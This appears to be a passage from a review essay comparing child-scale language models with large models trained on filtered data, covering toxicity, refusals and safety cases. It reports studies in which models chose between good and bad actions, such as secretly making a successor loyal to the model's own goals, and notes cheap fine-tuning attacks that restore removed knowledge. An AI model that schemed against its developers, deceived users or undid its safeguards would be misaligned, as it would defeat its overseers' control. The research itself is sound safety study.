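Many developers also filter out offensive or private material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. But according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering out offensive text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

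Li and colleagues ran the experiment with Olmo-1B and posts from the 4chan forum. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added 4chan posts until these made up as much as a quarter of the total. The models became better at recognising toxic language, but their own writing also became more toxic. They then tried several ways of detoxifying the models. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Another was preference training, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

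| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity, first test | Toxicity, second test | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
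| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% from 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the treatment did more damage to the model's general ability. Li and colleagues emphasise weak steering, which made the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one on both tests and barely raised its loss. When stronger steering had raised both models' losses to about the same level, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean one on the first test but no less toxic on the second. After preference training, it was less toxic on both. Adding more than 10 percent 4chan text made steering less effective again.

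Clean text can also leave a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still succeeded.

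| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated harmless | 43.8% |
| Harmless text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The rate fell to about 8 percent when they also marked harmful passages in the training text with a special tag and steered the finished model away from wording that made the tag likely.

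A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when this material appeared. When text was generated in the usual way, the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe before any instruction tuning. It also answered 6.0 percent of questions on a trivia test, compared with 12.7 percent for a model that had the rewritten material from the start. The safest models trained on safe text alone for the first 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, before rewritten harmful text and refusals were added.

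Maini and colleagues compare their approach to raising a child, who is sheltered at first and later learns about violence and injustice from adults who explain them. In one of their rewritten passages, a parent talks to a child about a photograph of a lynching. Their results therefore support explaining difficult subjects in language a child can follow, but not leaving those subjects out.

These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where removing text worked well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters try to prevent different things. Making a weapon requires exact facts, which appear in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no special facts, so a model can learn these tendencies from almost any text. It may also need examples of bad behaviour to recognise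 what to avoid. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence. It also means that the success rates in *Safety Pretraining* measure a model's willingness to help more than its ability to do damage.

### Adding examples of good conduct

The same approach may work for a model's behaviour as an AI system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave from stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most text about AI by dropping about 9 percent of documents. For two others, they kept that text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1 percent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

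They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Some scenarios resembled those in the synthetic documents, and others came from separate sources. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
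|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after all the models had gone through the same instruction tuning and preference training. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose badly in 34 percent of scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good examples. Adding the examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

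A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the unfiltered model's score of 45 percent doesn't mean it was inclined to scheme. A BabyLM model that didn't understand the scenarios would score about 50 percent and look worse than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues note that their questions measure which action a model tends to choose, not whether it could carry out that action.

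It is unclear whether this method would work at child scale. The good examples totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, more than 25 times the size of the larger BabyLM corpus. A child-scale corpus could hold far fewer, and a model that struggles to follow a short conversation may not learn much from a story about an AI system resisting temptation.

### The two kinds of model side by side

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of child-scale models with large models trained on filtered data. The closest is probably *KidLM* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2024), which trained models on 50 million words from websites for children, whose editors had checked the content. The models completed questions of the form "why are … so" for 151 social groups. Their completions were less toxic on average than those of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are more than 50 times larger. But the KidLM models started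 from RoBERTa, which had already learned from about 30 billion words, and neither of the larger models was a version with dangerous subjects filtered out.

The comparison below therefore combines separate experiments. Entries marked "measured" come from tests of that kind of model, and entries marked "inferred" are conclusions from other results.

| | Child-scale model | Large model trained on filtered text |
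|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Probably almost none (inferred) | At chance on the harder biology test (measured) |
| Offensive output | Some toxic text, at an unknown rate (measured) | Less than with toxic text included, but still some (measured) |
| Recognising harm | Probably poor (inferred) | Worse at spotting toxicity if the filter removed toxic text; can still recognise a removed subject (measured) |
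| Deliberate deception | Probably incapable of sustaining it (inferred) | Depends on general ability, which filtering mostly preserves (inferred) |
| Tamper resistance | Hard to make dangerous because it is so weak (inferred) | Much better than safeguards added later (measured), but perhaps reversible for under $100 (inferred) |
| Usefulness | Good at judging grammar, poor at conversation and facts (measured) | Close to an unfiltered model of the same size (measured) |

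The first entry is based on evidence that most BabyLM models score at chance on everyday knowledge. A model that doesn't know that an emptied cup has no water in it is very unlikely to know advanced virology. Offensive output is the only kind of harm in the table with direct evidence from child-scale models. Trhlik and colleagues found toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus, and Gul and colleagues report that models trained on it can produce hate speech.

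A model can recognise a subject removed from its training data more easily than it can recognise toxicity. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The models with medical tokens removed refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered models and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because a model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxic language mostly uses familiar words, so a model can't recognise it this way. The filtered models also had trouble separating one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily make such a model refuse questions about one removed subject and respond differently to another.

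The entry on child-scale tamper resistance needs the most caution. The attack on *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, probably more than the entire BabyLM corpus, so the same attack on a BabyLM model would amount to training a new small model on biology. The result would probably still be too weak to help anyone, and an attacker who could download a more capable model would have no reason to start with a BabyLM model.

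### Safety through inability

The best argument for child-scale models is that their developers can more easily show that they are safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind argues that the system is unable to do a particular harm. O'Brien and colleagues want to support such arguments by showing that their models still lack the filtered-out knowledge when attacked. The developer of a BabyLM model could also have people read the whole corpus, while the developers of a large filtered model have to rely on their filtering software.

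However, the child-level text may contribute little to this safety. Rathi and Radford tried to test models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters on medical exam questions, but even the unfiltered models were too weak for filtering to make a visible difference. Most BabyLM models are far smaller. A model of that size trained on the same amount of ordinary web text would probably also contain too little knowledge to help make a weapon, because both the model and its corpus would be small.

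The opposing argument is that this safety comes only from inability and disappears as a model becomes more useful. Testing both arguments fairly requires comparing models that can do the same job.

A BabyLM model can flag ungrammatical sentences fairly well. A large model trained on filtered data can too, but it has many other abilities that a user might exploit, so the small model is easier to vouch for. The small model would also produce no text of its own in this role, so the toxic sentences in its corpus would matter less. A small model is also easier to vouch for in a toy that tells simple stories. A model trained on TinyStories will produce nonsense if asked about explosives, while a large model whose training data was filtered only for biology might answer. The toy's developer would still have to check the stories for violence.

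The advantage disappears if the model has to answer general questions or hold a conversation, because no BabyLM model can do either reliably. A developer could try to add these abilities with more text, more parameters or a search tool, but each removes part of the inability that made the model safe. Web text adds facts that nobody has checked by hand. Better in-context learning lets the model use a dangerous passage in its prompt, as the filtered models did. BabyLM models' weak in-context learning protects them from that attack, but it also prevents them from summarising a letter or answering questions about a user's own notes. A developer who makes the model useful in these ways will end up with a large corpus that needs filtering anyway.

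A filtered model is also safe because of what it cannot do, but it lacks ability only in the removed subject. In the experiments on medicine and viral proteins, the gap between its ability in that subject and in others widened as models grew. A larger filtered model can therefore be more useful without automatically being more dangerous in the removed subject, at least at the sizes tested so far, which are small compared with today's leading models. Someone with the right text and a modest budget can still overcome this protection.

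Neither kind of inability offers much protection against deception in a useful model. To deceive someone deliberately, a model has to keep track of what is true and what the other person believes, and keep its statements consistent with the false version. The leading BabyLM model of September 2026 followed objects between boxes correctly in only three cases out of ten, so it almost certainly could not sustain a lie. But a helpful assistant needs the same skills, for instance to notice and explain a user's misunderstanding. Filtering out biology doesn't remove these skills from a large model, and a child-scale model would have to acquire them to become useful. Like the developer of a large model, its developer would then have to influence what the model tends to do with them, for instance by adding examples of good conduct.
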